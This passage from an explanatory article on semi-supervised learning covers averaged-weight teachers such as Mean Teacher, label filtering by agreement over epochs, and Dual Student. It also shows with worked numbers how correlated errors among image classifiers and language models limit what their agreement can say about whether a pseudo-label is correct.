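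### How long does an old prediction last?

An average that smooths out noise also delays corrections. Suppose the stored target for a photograph of a fox gives "dog" a probability of 1, and the network then switches to "fox" with a probability of 1 in every later epoch. With a decay of 0.6, the share of "dog" in the target shrinks as follows:

| Epochs since the switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
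| Probability of "dog" in the target | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

The wrong class still leads after one epoch, loses its lead after two and falls below 10 per cent after five. The change takes longer if the network is less confident in the new class. If the stored target gives "dog" 0.95 and the network now gives it 0.45, with the rest on "fox", then "dog" keeps its lead until the fifth epoch. These figures also assume that the network's new prediction stays the same. In practice, the old target pulls the prediction back towards "dog".

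In Mean Teacher, with a decay of 0.999 per step, a fraction 0.999ⁿ of the old weight average remains after n steps. It falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 steps and to one tenth after about 2,300. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 500 steps with batches of 100, so the half-life is 1.39 epochs, almost the same as the 1.36 epochs of temporal ensembling. However, Mean Teacher updates its average 500 times per epoch instead of once. These figures apply only to the weights. A network's output is not proportional to its weights, so its predictions may change earlier or later.

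The best averaging period also changes during training. In their experiments on house numbers, Tarvainen and Valpola used a decay of 0.99 (a half-life of 69 steps) for the first 40,000 steps and 0.999 afterwards. The student improves quickly at first, so its old, inaccurate weights should fade quickly from the teacher's average.

### Results on two image benchmarks

The table shows test error rates on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of 73,257 training images of house numbers. All the networks have a similar 13-layer design, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

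| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 500 labels | SVHN, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (Laine and Aila) | 34.85% | 31.59% | – |
| Labels only (Tarvainen and Valpola) | 20.66% | 16.88% | 27.77% |
| Π-model (Laine and Aila) | 12.36% | 6.65% | – |
| Π-model (Tarvainen and Valpola) | 13.20% | 6.83% | 9.69% |
| Temporal ensembling | 12.16% | 5.12% | – |
| Mean Teacher | 12.31% | 4.18% | 4.35% |

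Laine and Aila reported that temporal ensembling cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85 to 12.16 per cent, a reduction of about 65 per cent, but their baseline was weak. Tarvainen and Valpola reached 20.66 per cent with the same number of labels and no unlabelled data, using a similar network and stopping training early to prevent overfitting. Mean Teacher removed about 40 per cent of the errors relative to this stronger baseline.

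Averaging over time helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. With 250 SVHN labels, Mean Teacher's error was less than half that of the Π-model, and about the same as the 4.42 per cent that temporal ensembling reached with 1,000 labels. On CIFAR-10, the error rates of the Π-model, temporal ensembling and Mean Teacher were within about a point of one another, so most of the gain there came from consistency under noise. Mean Teacher did no better than temporal ensembling. Replacing Mean Teacher's 13-layer network with a more modern one lowered its error to 6.28 per cent, a much larger change than the choice of teacher made.

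### Filtering examples by agreement over epochs

A record of past predictions can also decide which labels to use. Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019), in *SELF*, use it on datasets where many of the given labels are wrong, for example because they come from web pages. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a Mean Teacher model, using only the labels that the filter currently accepts for the classification loss.
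2. Add the model's new predictions for every image to a moving average.
3. Accept an original label only if it matches the top class in this average.
4. Keep the images with rejected labels as unlabelled data.

The filter tests all the original labels again in every round, so it can restore a correct label that it once rejected. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a cat mislabelled "tiger". Other cats in the data push the model's prediction towards "cat", while the wrong label pulls it towards "tiger". A filter that checks only one epoch may get "tiger", but the average prediction across epochs is less likely to be wrong.

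They tested this on CIFAR-10 after changing 80 per cent of the labels at random. The full method reached 69.91 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.40 per cent without the averaged predictions. With 40 per cent wrong labels, the average made almost no difference (93.70 against 93.77 per cent), presumably because a single prediction was already reliable enough. Discarding the rejected images, instead of keeping them as unlabelled data, lowered the accuracy at 80 per cent noise to 59.98 per cent.

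This filter compares the network's predictions with labels from an outside source. For unlabelled examples there is no such source, so a filter can only compare the network's predictions with one another. Zhou, Wang and Bilmes (2020), in *Time-Consistent Self-Supervision for Semi-Supervised Learning*, do this with an instability score a(x), which adds two quantities. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the previous and current class probabilities, a measure that is zero when they are identical. The other is the change in the log-probability of the previously predicted class. A moving average then gives each example's time-consistency c(x):

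c(x) ← γ · (−a(x)) + (1 − γ) · c(x)

Zhou and colleagues also use an averaged teacher for their targets, but note that it cannot filter out examples whose predictions keep changing. Their method trains on labelled data alone for ten epochs, then adds a tenth of the unlabelled pool, favouring the most consistent examples. The number added grows by 0.5 per cent per epoch, which would cover the whole pool after about 460 of the 680 epochs. An example's consistency therefore mainly determines when it enters training, although a separate filter removes predictions with very high or very low confidence.

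Replacing the time-consistency score with random selection, while leaving the rest of the method unchanged, raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.04 to 12.25 per cent with 500 labels, but only from 3.54 to 4.05 per cent with 4,000. Selection matters more when labels are scarce, probably because more of the early pseudo-labels are wrong. In another experiment, a network trained on 15,000 labelled images made predictions for 35,000 others. At strict thresholds, time-consistency separated correct from incorrect predictions better than confidence did. However, it cannot detect mistakes that the network makes consistently, such as always classifying a certain fox as a dog.

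Other methods measure stability over different periods. *ST++* (2021) compares the object outlines that several saved versions of a network predict for each image, and retrains on the most stable images first. *VCC-INFUSE* (2024) compares the current prediction with the average prediction over the last K epochs, but sets K to 1 so that the stability score reacts quickly to unusual changes.

### When the teacher becomes a copy of the student

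Averaging over time gives up some of the independence that separate models have. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dual Student* that this limits every method with an averaged teacher, because the average of a converging network converges to that same network.

Suppose that after step T the student's weights stay within a distance ε of their final value Θ. After n more steps, the teacher's distance from Θ is at most:

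αⁿ · |θ′_T − Θ| + (1 − αⁿ) · ε

The first term is what remains of the teacher's distance from the student at step T, and it shrinks towards zero. The second term is at most ε, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a late enough T. The teacher therefore ends up with the same weights as the student. A teacher with a decay of 0.999 is 999 steps behind a student that moves at a steady rate. As the student slows down, it covers less distance in those 999 steps, so the gap closes.

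If the student is wrong about an example at that stage, the teacher will usually be wrong too, and its target will reinforce the mistake. The two still receive different noise, so training continues much as in the Π-model, but the teacher adds no new information. This objection applies mostly to the later part of training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues also found that the average matches the current network once the learning rate approaches zero, but is clearly better before then.

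Ke and colleagues measured this coupling on CIFAR-10 by tracking the distance between two networks' weights and between their predictions. Both distances were small between a student and its averaged teacher, and they approached zero as training went on. Two independently trained networks stayed further apart on both measures. The distance between predictions is the better evidence, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

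Dual Student replaces the teacher with a second student that starts from different random weights. Simply penalising all differences between the two could make them copy each other's mistakes, so each learns from the other only on stable samples. An image is stable for a student if it meets two conditions:

- The student predicts the same class for two randomly altered versions of the image.
- Its confidence on at least one version exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 for CIFAR-10.

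If an image is stable for only one student, that student's prediction becomes a target for the other. If it is stable for both, the target comes from the student whose two predictions are closer together. If it is stable for neither, neither student receives a target from the other. Unlike Mean Teacher, this method rejects some targets, although about 85 per cent of the test images were stable on average.

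The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels after 300 epochs. FastSWA is another way of averaging weights, here added to Mean Teacher.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean Teacher | 18.78% |
| Mean Teacher with fastSWA | 16.84% |
| Two students, penalised for all differences | 17.38% |
| Dual Student | 15.74% |
| Four students, in random pairs | 14.97% |
| Eight students, in random pairs | 14.77% |
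| Dual Student with a larger partner network | 12.39% |

Ke and colleagues highlight the fall from 16.84 to 12.39 per cent, but only 1.10 points of it come from the standard Dual Student. The other 3.35 points come from giving one student a different, stronger design with 11.6 million parameters, while the network that the table evaluates has 3.1 million. Adding the stable-sample rule to two students lowers the figure from 17.38 to 15.74 per cent.

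*Dual Student* thus supports using a second source of information, especially a more capable one, but its selection rule has a weakness in relying on stable predictions. *Collaboration of Teachers for Semi-supervised Object Detection* (2024) argues that stability under different alterations shows that a model is robust, not that its pseudo-labels are accurate.

### What is used now

Teachers with averaged weights remain common. In 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Semi-Supervised Framework with Supervised Contrastive Learning for Sugarcane Leaf Disease Detection* used Mean Teacher to classify leaf images, and *MOPDA* used a teacher with a decay of 0.999 to detect industrial anomalies with the help of language. *Syn2DRE* (2026), which finds relations between entities in documents, also averages weights, with a decay of about 0.995, but adds a second, different model to reduce confirmation bias.

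In image classification, many current methods combine a teacher with a confidence threshold. The teacher labels a slightly altered image, and the student learns to predict that label from a heavily altered version. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student*, describe this teacher as either a direct copy of the student or a moving average of it. They show that, because of this link, training the student on harder images can make the teacher worse even when a student can learn from those images. With two labels per class on CIFAR-100, stronger alterations lowered the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 77.92 to 75.25 per cent and that of the final model from 78.46 to 76.27 per cent. A new model trained under the stronger alterations, but with fixed pseudo-labels from the earlier run, reached 78.80 per cent.

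One remedy is to train a separate network on very heavily altered images, using the teacher's labels. After an initial period without replacement, this network's weights replace the student's every 2.5 per cent of the training time. Between replacements, its training cannot affect the teacher.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, found that adjusting a small part of a large pretrained vision model on the labelled examples alone often matches semi-supervised methods. To gain more from the unlabelled data, they use self-training with an ensemble of separate models, combining pseudo-labels from different pretrained networks and different ways of adjusting them.

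## What does agreement among models say about whether a label is right?

Agreement is strong evidence for a label if the models make their mistakes independently. It is much weaker evidence if they tend to get the same examples wrong. In the six-image example, all three models labelled image 3, a fox, as a dog. These shared mistakes are called correlated errors. Real models make them often, and how often they happen matters more than how many models agree.

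### Agreement between independent models

Suppose three models each sort images into two classes and label 80 per cent of them correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of images and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent. With only two classes, models that are wrong about the same image give it the same label, so the three agree on 52 per cent of images. Of these unanimous labels, 51.2/52 = 98.5 per cent are correct.

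Each model here is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so each additional model that agrees multiplies the odds that the label is right by four. The odds are 4 to 1 with one model, 64 to 1 with three, and about a million to 1 with ten. However, ten such models agree on only 11 per cent of images, so requiring them all to agree leaves most images unlabelled. A majority vote labels every image, and its accuracy rises from 89.6 per cent with three models to 98.8 per cent with eleven.

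### Why disagreement can limit the error

This calculation requires each model's accuracy, which we normally need labelled data to measure. In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester showed in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that unlabelled data can be almost enough to estimate it. Like Blum and Mitchell, they assumed that the two classifiers in co-training use feature sets that are independent once the class is known.

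Take all the examples that the second classifier assigns to class i, and let dᵢ be the share of them that the first classifier labels differently. With enough unlabelled data for sampling error to be negligible, the result is:

error of the first classifier on class i ≤ dᵢ / (1 − 2dᵢ)

If the classifiers disagree on 5 per cent of these examples, the error is at most 5.6 per cent, and if they disagree on 10 per cent, it is at most 12.5 per cent. The formula gives no limit once dᵢ reaches one half. With a finite sample, the bound also includes a correction that grows with the complexity of the classifiers and shrinks with the number of examples. The classifiers may abstain on some examples, and the bound then covers only the ones they label. This supports accepting some pseudo-labels and leaving the rest of the pool unlabelled.

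Unlabelled data cannot show which class is which. Two classifiers that label every cat a dog and every dog a cat agree perfectly, so a few labelled examples are still needed to match the classifiers' groups to the right names.

The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the two classifiers' inputs are independent given the true class. Suppose a classifier that uses the text of web pages mislabels a tenth of all course pages because their wording is unusual. Under the assumption, the links to these pages look like the links to any other course page. A classifier that uses only links will therefore label them as accurately as the rest, and most of the first classifier's mistakes will show up as disagreements. Dasgupta and colleagues express this in terms of information, with one classifier's output carrying information about the other's only through the true class. Two such classifiers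 can agree often only if both outputs correlate strongly with the true class.

Without independence, the classifiers can agree for reasons other than being right. Suppose one university words both its course pages and the links to them unusually, so that both classifiers mislabel the same 10 per cent of pages. On the remaining pages, each independently mislabels 1 per cent. They disagree on only 1.8 per cent of all pages. If mistakes are equally common in both classes, the formula gives 1.8 per cent as the upper bound on each classifier's error rate, but the true rate is 10.9 per cent.

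Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is "at best only approximately true in practice", and suggest relaxing it by letting the two feature sets share a small amount of additional information. Most ensembles violate the assumption more than co-training does, because their members all use the same features.

### The same calculation with shared mistakes

Now keep every model at 80 per cent accuracy, but let all of them make the same mistake on 10 per cent of images. On the other 90 per cent, their mistakes are independent. To reach 80 per cent overall, each model has to be right on 0.8/0.9 = 88.9 per cent of those other images. For three models, the unanimous labels consist of:

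- images that all three label correctly: 0.9 × 0.889³ = 63.2 per cent of the total
- images that all three get wrong by coincidence: 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.1 per cent
- images with the shared mistake: 10 per cent

The models now agree on 73.3 per cent of images, with a purity of 63.2/73.3 = 86.2 per cent. The table compares this case with that of independent models for ensembles of different sizes.

| Models | Purity, independent | Coverage, independent | Purity, shared mistakes | Coverage, shared mistakes |
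|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 68.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 52.0% | 86.2% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 32.8% | 83.3% | 59.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 10.7% | 73.5% | 37.7% |

When models share some mistakes, purity is highest with two models and falls as more are added. Few coincidental errors remain after the second model, and each further model rejects about 11 per cent of the remaining correct labels but none of the shared mistakes. Requiring ten models to agree gives lower purity than accepting every label from one model.

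Coverage is misleading here because someone with only unlabelled data would see the three models agree on 73 per cent of images instead of 52 per cent, and might take this as a sign of better labels.

A majority vote does not lose correct labels in this way, but it cannot correct the shared mistakes. Its accuracy rises from 86.9 per cent with three models to 89.0 per cent with five, and levels off at 90 per cent.

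The example is extreme because every model makes all the shared mistakes. If one model in ten avoided each of these mistakes, requiring a large ensemble to agree unanimously would remove many of them, though it would still discard most of the correct labels.

### A floor that more models cannot remove

For two models, a short formula separates the effect of accuracy from that of shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true:

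P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two models fail on exactly the same examples. In the shared-mistake example, ρ is 0.44, so the formula gives 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 11 per cent, nearly three times the 4 per cent for independent errors.

The accuracy of two models alone gives only a rough idea of how often both are wrong on the same example. Gorbett and colleagues give the case of two models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 per cent of examples, but if the better model is wrong only where the other is too, both are wrong on 5 per cent.

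Correlation also reduces how much information each additional vote adds. By the standard formula for the variance of an average, nine votes with a correlation of 0.44 carry about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2 independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

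Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out what happens as the number of models grows without limit. In their analysis, shared difficulty is a matter of degree. For each question, model j has a hidden score:

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

U is how easy the question is for models in general and is the same for all of them, while ξⱼ is model j's own random noise. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold set by its overall accuracy. The ρ in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores, so its values are not directly comparable with the correlation between errors above.

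With very many models, the individual noise averages out and the result of the vote depends only on U. Some questions are hard enough that more than half of all models get them wrong, and adding models does not change the outcome on those. If every model has accuracy α, they make up this share of all questions:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Turkmen and colleagues prove that this floor applies to any method of combining yes-or-no answers, including the best possible one, as long as all models have the same accuracy and every pair has the same correlation. For models that are 80 per cent accurate, it takes these values:

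| Correlation of hidden scores | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 17.3% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.55 is realistic. Turkmen and colleagues measured this average among twelve language models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that they converted to yes-or-no form. On film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, the average was 0.90. When they fitted the hidden-score model to how often each pair of models failed together on the medical questions, it also closely reproduced how often three, four or more models failed on the same question.

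The best ensemble tested on the medical questions had five models and an error rate of 16.3 per cent. GPT-5-chat, the most accurate single model, had an error rate of 16.9 per cent in one of the runs, so using four more models lowered the error rate by about half a percentage point. Improvement also levels off with larger ensembles partly because the combination method has to estimate how likely each pattern of answers is to be right, and with many models most patterns are too rare for a good estimate.

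Choosing models only for their differences did not work well. Under one selection rule that penalised similar answers, two of the first three models chosen had accuracies of about 66 per cent, and the ensemble's error levelled off at around 17.3 per cent. The more successful rule chose strong models from different developers. Adding a weaker model can lower the correlation between models without improving the ensemble, because its errors add more shared mistakes than its independence removes.

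### When wrong answers can differ

Agreement is stronger evidence that a label is right when there are more than two classes, because models that are wrong may give different wrong answers. If three independent models choose among ten classes and spread their mistakes evenly, the share of their unanimous labels that are correct rises to 99.98 per cent, from 98.5 per cent with two classes.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turned this into a condition under which agreement proves that an answer is right. Suppose that the most popular wrong answer never receives more than 1/L of the wrong votes. If L is 1, all the wrong votes may go to one answer. If L is 3, the most popular wrong answer gets at most a third of them. The proof takes three steps:

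1. If the top answer is wrong, it is also the most popular wrong answer.
2. It therefore has at most 1/L of the wrong votes, and there cannot be more wrong votes than votes.
3. A wrong top answer therefore has at most 1/L of all votes, so an answer with a larger share must be right.

With L = 2, any answer with more than half the votes is right, and with L = 4, any answer with more than a quarter is right. With L = 1, even a unanimous answer can be wrong. L is always 1 when there are two classes, because there is only one wrong answer to choose.

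To measure L, Khanbayov and Kurban drew charts from known data, each in eight styles that differed in features such as colours, fonts and plotting software. They then asked three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, questions about the charts. The votes were one model's answers for the eight versions of a chart, rather than answers from several models, but the proof applies to both cases.

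On questions where the top answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third. L is 1.33 when, for example, six of the eight votes go to one wrong answer and two go to another. A median of 1.33 corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent agreement, and 1.50 corresponds to 67 per cent.

However, a threshold based on the median does not guarantee correct labels, because about half of the wrong top answers have a lower L. In 27 to 31 per cent of these cases, L was exactly 1, so all the wrong votes went to the same answer. No threshold below 100 per cent rules out such cases, and neither does unanimity if the correct answer gets no votes. Calculating L also requires the correct answers, so in practice it has to be estimated from similar labelled data.

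Agreement still helped to predict whether an answer was right. Answers with very low agreement were almost always wrong, and 86 to 92 per cent of those with the highest agreement were right. The other 8 to 14 per cent were shared mistakes, which tended to involve particular kinds of chart. Scatter plots accounted for 150 of the smallest model's 215 wrong top answers.

Repeated answers reveal a mistake only if the conditions vary in a way that affects it. A software fault in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment showed this by accident. In one version, the program drew every chart with the same plotting software without warning, although the other style settings still varied. On all three models, agreement was then a worse guide to correctness than the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. After Khanbayov and Kurban repaired the fault, agreement was a better guide than those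 probabilities on two models and about equal on the third.

### How often do real models fail together?

Image classifiers that differ only in their random starting points share many mistakes. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained 100 such networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. On average, a network mislabelled 33.7 per cent of test images, and two networks gave different labels on 30.7 per cent.

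These averages put a lower limit on how often two networks are wrong on the same image. Their error rates add up to 67.4 per cent. The networks disagree on 30.7 per cent of images, including every image that only one of them gets wrong, so those images account for at most 30.7 points of the total. At least 36.7 points must come from images that both get wrong. Each of these images counts twice, so both networks are wrong on at least 18.4 per cent of images, and when one is wrong, the other is too at least 54 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, these figures would be 11.4 and 34 per cent.

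*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

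Even models with nothing in common would pick the same wrong option more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. For pseudo-labelling, the reason they agree doesn't matter, because the label is wrong either way.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They started from error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues had developed in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people:

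k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share to expect from independent models with the same accuracies. The correction is necessary because accurate models are usually right together. Two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy already match on 82 per cent of examples. In the shared-mistake example, c_obs is 0.82 and c_exp is 0.68, so k is 0.44.

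Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Questions with a wrong official answer could explain part of this trend. Strong models that agree on the correct answer to such a question would count as sharing a mistake, and these cases make up a larger part of the remaining errors as models improve.

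In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option legal questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

Comparing the vote with the best model understates how well voting worked. The 15 models had an average accuracy of about 75 per cent, and the vote was almost 10 points more accurate than that and beat 11 of them. Choosing the best model in advance would also have required labelled questions. The harm from correlated errors is clearer from a comparison with 15 models that have the same average accuracy but independent errors, whose majority vote would be about 98 per cent accurate.

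Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and conclude that the models' combined knowledge includes the answers but voting cannot recover them. This figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models each picked one of the four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 per cent of questions.

Some of the shared failures were due to the questions. A few of the hardest referred to a document the models did not have, or to a court ruling from after their training. One had an answer option that contradicted itself. Unlabelled data can contain similar cases, such as a photograph too blurred to identify the animal. Every model then has to guess from the same incomplete evidence, and their agreement may reflect only similar biases in how they guess.

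### Where shared mistakes come from

Shared training data is one reason networks are wrong on the same images. Jiang and colleagues compared networks that saw the same images with networks that saw entirely separate sets of the same size. The error rates were almost equal, at 33.7 and 33.6 per cent, but the average disagreement was 30.7 per cent with shared data and 34.8 per cent with separate data. Separate data therefore helped only a little, and by the same arithmetic as before, those networks were still both wrong on at least 16 per cent of images. They had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of photographs, and some images are harder than others.

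Among language models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture also raised the rate of identical mistakes, by 7.6 percentage points, and a shared developer raised it by 6.6 points. These effects are moderate next to the average rate of 42 per cent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

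In a preliminary analysis of two further explanations, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which have had later training in following requests. Switching from the usual transformer architecture to Mamba did not seem to be enough to make the mistakes more diverse. Both results suggest that training data affects how similar models' mistakes are at least as much as architecture does.

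Pretraining is a likely source of shared errors. Different developers train on much of the same public text, and different image models often start from networks trained on the same large photo collections. The models can all learn an error that is widespread in this material. Several pretrained models combined are therefore less independent than their number suggests.

The small labelled set in semi-supervised learning is another source of shared errors. If all the labelled foxes have red fur, every model in the ensemble may label an Arctic fox as a dog. Starting the models from different random points doesn't add the missing kind of fox, and neither do the bootstrap samples in tri-training, which only change which labelled examples each model sees. The models may become even more alike when they train on one another's labels.

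Using models from different families reduces the correlation, but the benefit can be small. Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families on the medical questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to classify each claim as true or false. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

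The formula for two models explains this. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

### Estimating average accuracy from disagreement

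Agreement cannot guarantee that a label is right, but the overall rate of disagreement can be a good estimate of how accurate the models are. Jiang and colleagues found that, across different network sizes and training settings, the share of unlabelled test images on which two networks disagreed was close to the share that a single network got wrong. With 10,000 training images, the two networks disagreed on 30.7 per cent of the test images, and a single network got 33.7 per cent wrong.

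This is possible only because the networks share many mistakes. With two classes, independent models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would disagree on 32 per cent of examples. In the shared-mistake example, they disagree on 17.8 per cent, which is much closer to their error rate.

Jiang and colleagues proved that average disagreement equals average error if the ensemble is calibrated. In a calibrated ensemble, among images to which 90 per cent of all possible training runs would give a certain label, that label is right 90 per cent of the time. For example, if 90 per cent of networks label each of 100 images "cat", 90 of the images show cats and 10 show dogs.

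- **Disagreement:** two randomly chosen networks differ on an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so they disagree on 18 images on average.
- **Error:** a random network is wrong about 10 per cent of the 90 cats, which is 9 images, and about 90 per cent of the 10 dogs, which is another 9. It therefore makes 18 mistakes on average.

The totals match, but the calculation does not identify which ten images are the dogs, because the networks agree just as much about the dogs as about the cats. The disagreement rate is 18 per cent on every image, while a randomly chosen network is wrong 10 per cent of the time on each cat image and 90 per cent of the time on each dog image. The differences between the error and disagreement rates cancel out only over the whole group. A pseudo-label has to be right for one particular image, so an accurate average is not enough to show that it is correct.

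Two models' average error and disagreement rates do not determine the purity of the labels they agree on. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two networks agreed on 69.3 per cent of images, and given only these rates, the purity of the agreed labels could be anywhere from about 74 to 96 per cent. The purity also depends on how often both networks give the same wrong label and how often they give different wrong labels, which can vary without changing the average rates.

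Under perfect calibration, a label that every possible training run produced would always be right. But a small ensemble approximates the set of all possible runs poorly. Jiang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.10 for 100 networks and 0.45 for two, where zero is perfect. Two networks can therefore agree on many images that they both get wrong, even though their disagreement rate estimates their average error well.

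Agreement between models can also help to estimate accuracy on data from a new source. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when neural networks' accuracy on new data rises in a straight line with their accuracy on the original data, the agreement between pairs of networks does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement needs no labels, so researchers can find the line from unlabelled data and use it to convert a network's known accuracy on the original data into an estimate for the new data. If the agreement rates do not form a line, researchers have reason to distrust the estimate. The pattern held across a wide range of networks and data sets, but the paper does not claim that it is universal.

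The equality between disagreement and error is less reliable under such a change. Jiang and colleagues found that it held approximately for many combinations of training and test data drawn from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Among pretrained networks, it failed for three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. The estimate may therefore fail when models perform poorly, which is when it would be most useful. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels.

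### Finding some shared mistakes without labels

In some tasks, logic can show that two models have made the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of these pairs, they also both accept the true claim, so these shared mistakes can be detected without labels. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and look like correct ones. The six detectable cases are therefore a minimum for the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

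They applied this method to the models' written answers, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes too often. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The contradictions revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the shared mistakes, depending on the data set. The method is least useful for models that have learned to answer opposite claims consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when wrong.

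## How does training on its own labels make a model's errors harder to undo?

As a model grows more certain of a wrong pseudo-label, it becomes more likely to assign that label again in the next round, and reversing the prediction requires a larger change to the model. In an ensemble, training on shared labels also removes the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake.

### One wrong label, step by step

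Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a fox probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for fox and 0.1 for cat, so the hard pseudo-label is "dog". Training changes the scores according to the differences between target and prediction, which are +0.5 for dog, −0.4 for fox and −0.1 for cat. These differences would be the same if the animal were a dog, because the calculation does not use the true class.

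The table tracks the photograph over ten updates, assuming that each score changes by exactly this difference and that no other image affects its scores. Dog's lead is the dog score minus the fox score, which equals the logarithm of dog's probability divided by fox's.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dog | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Probability of fox | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
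| Dog's lead in score | 0.22 | 1.12 | 1.65 | 2.50 | 3.20 |

A true label would correct the error quickly, since the correction is largest when the network is confidently wrong. An unlabelled photograph has none, so the error can only be corrected indirectly, through photographs of other foxes with similar features. At the start, these would have to shift the scores by 0.22 to change the prediction. After ten updates, they would have to shift the scores by 3.20, about 14 times as far, while training on the pseudo-label keeps pushing them the other way.

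Errors do not become harder to undo in this way if the model trains on its own current soft outputs. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), Kumar, Ma and Liang proved that a model already minimises the loss on its own soft labels, so training on them may never change it. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) extends this to repeated rounds, showing that each classifier reproduces the one before it if the loss has a single minimum and there is no regularisation (here, a penalty on large weights).

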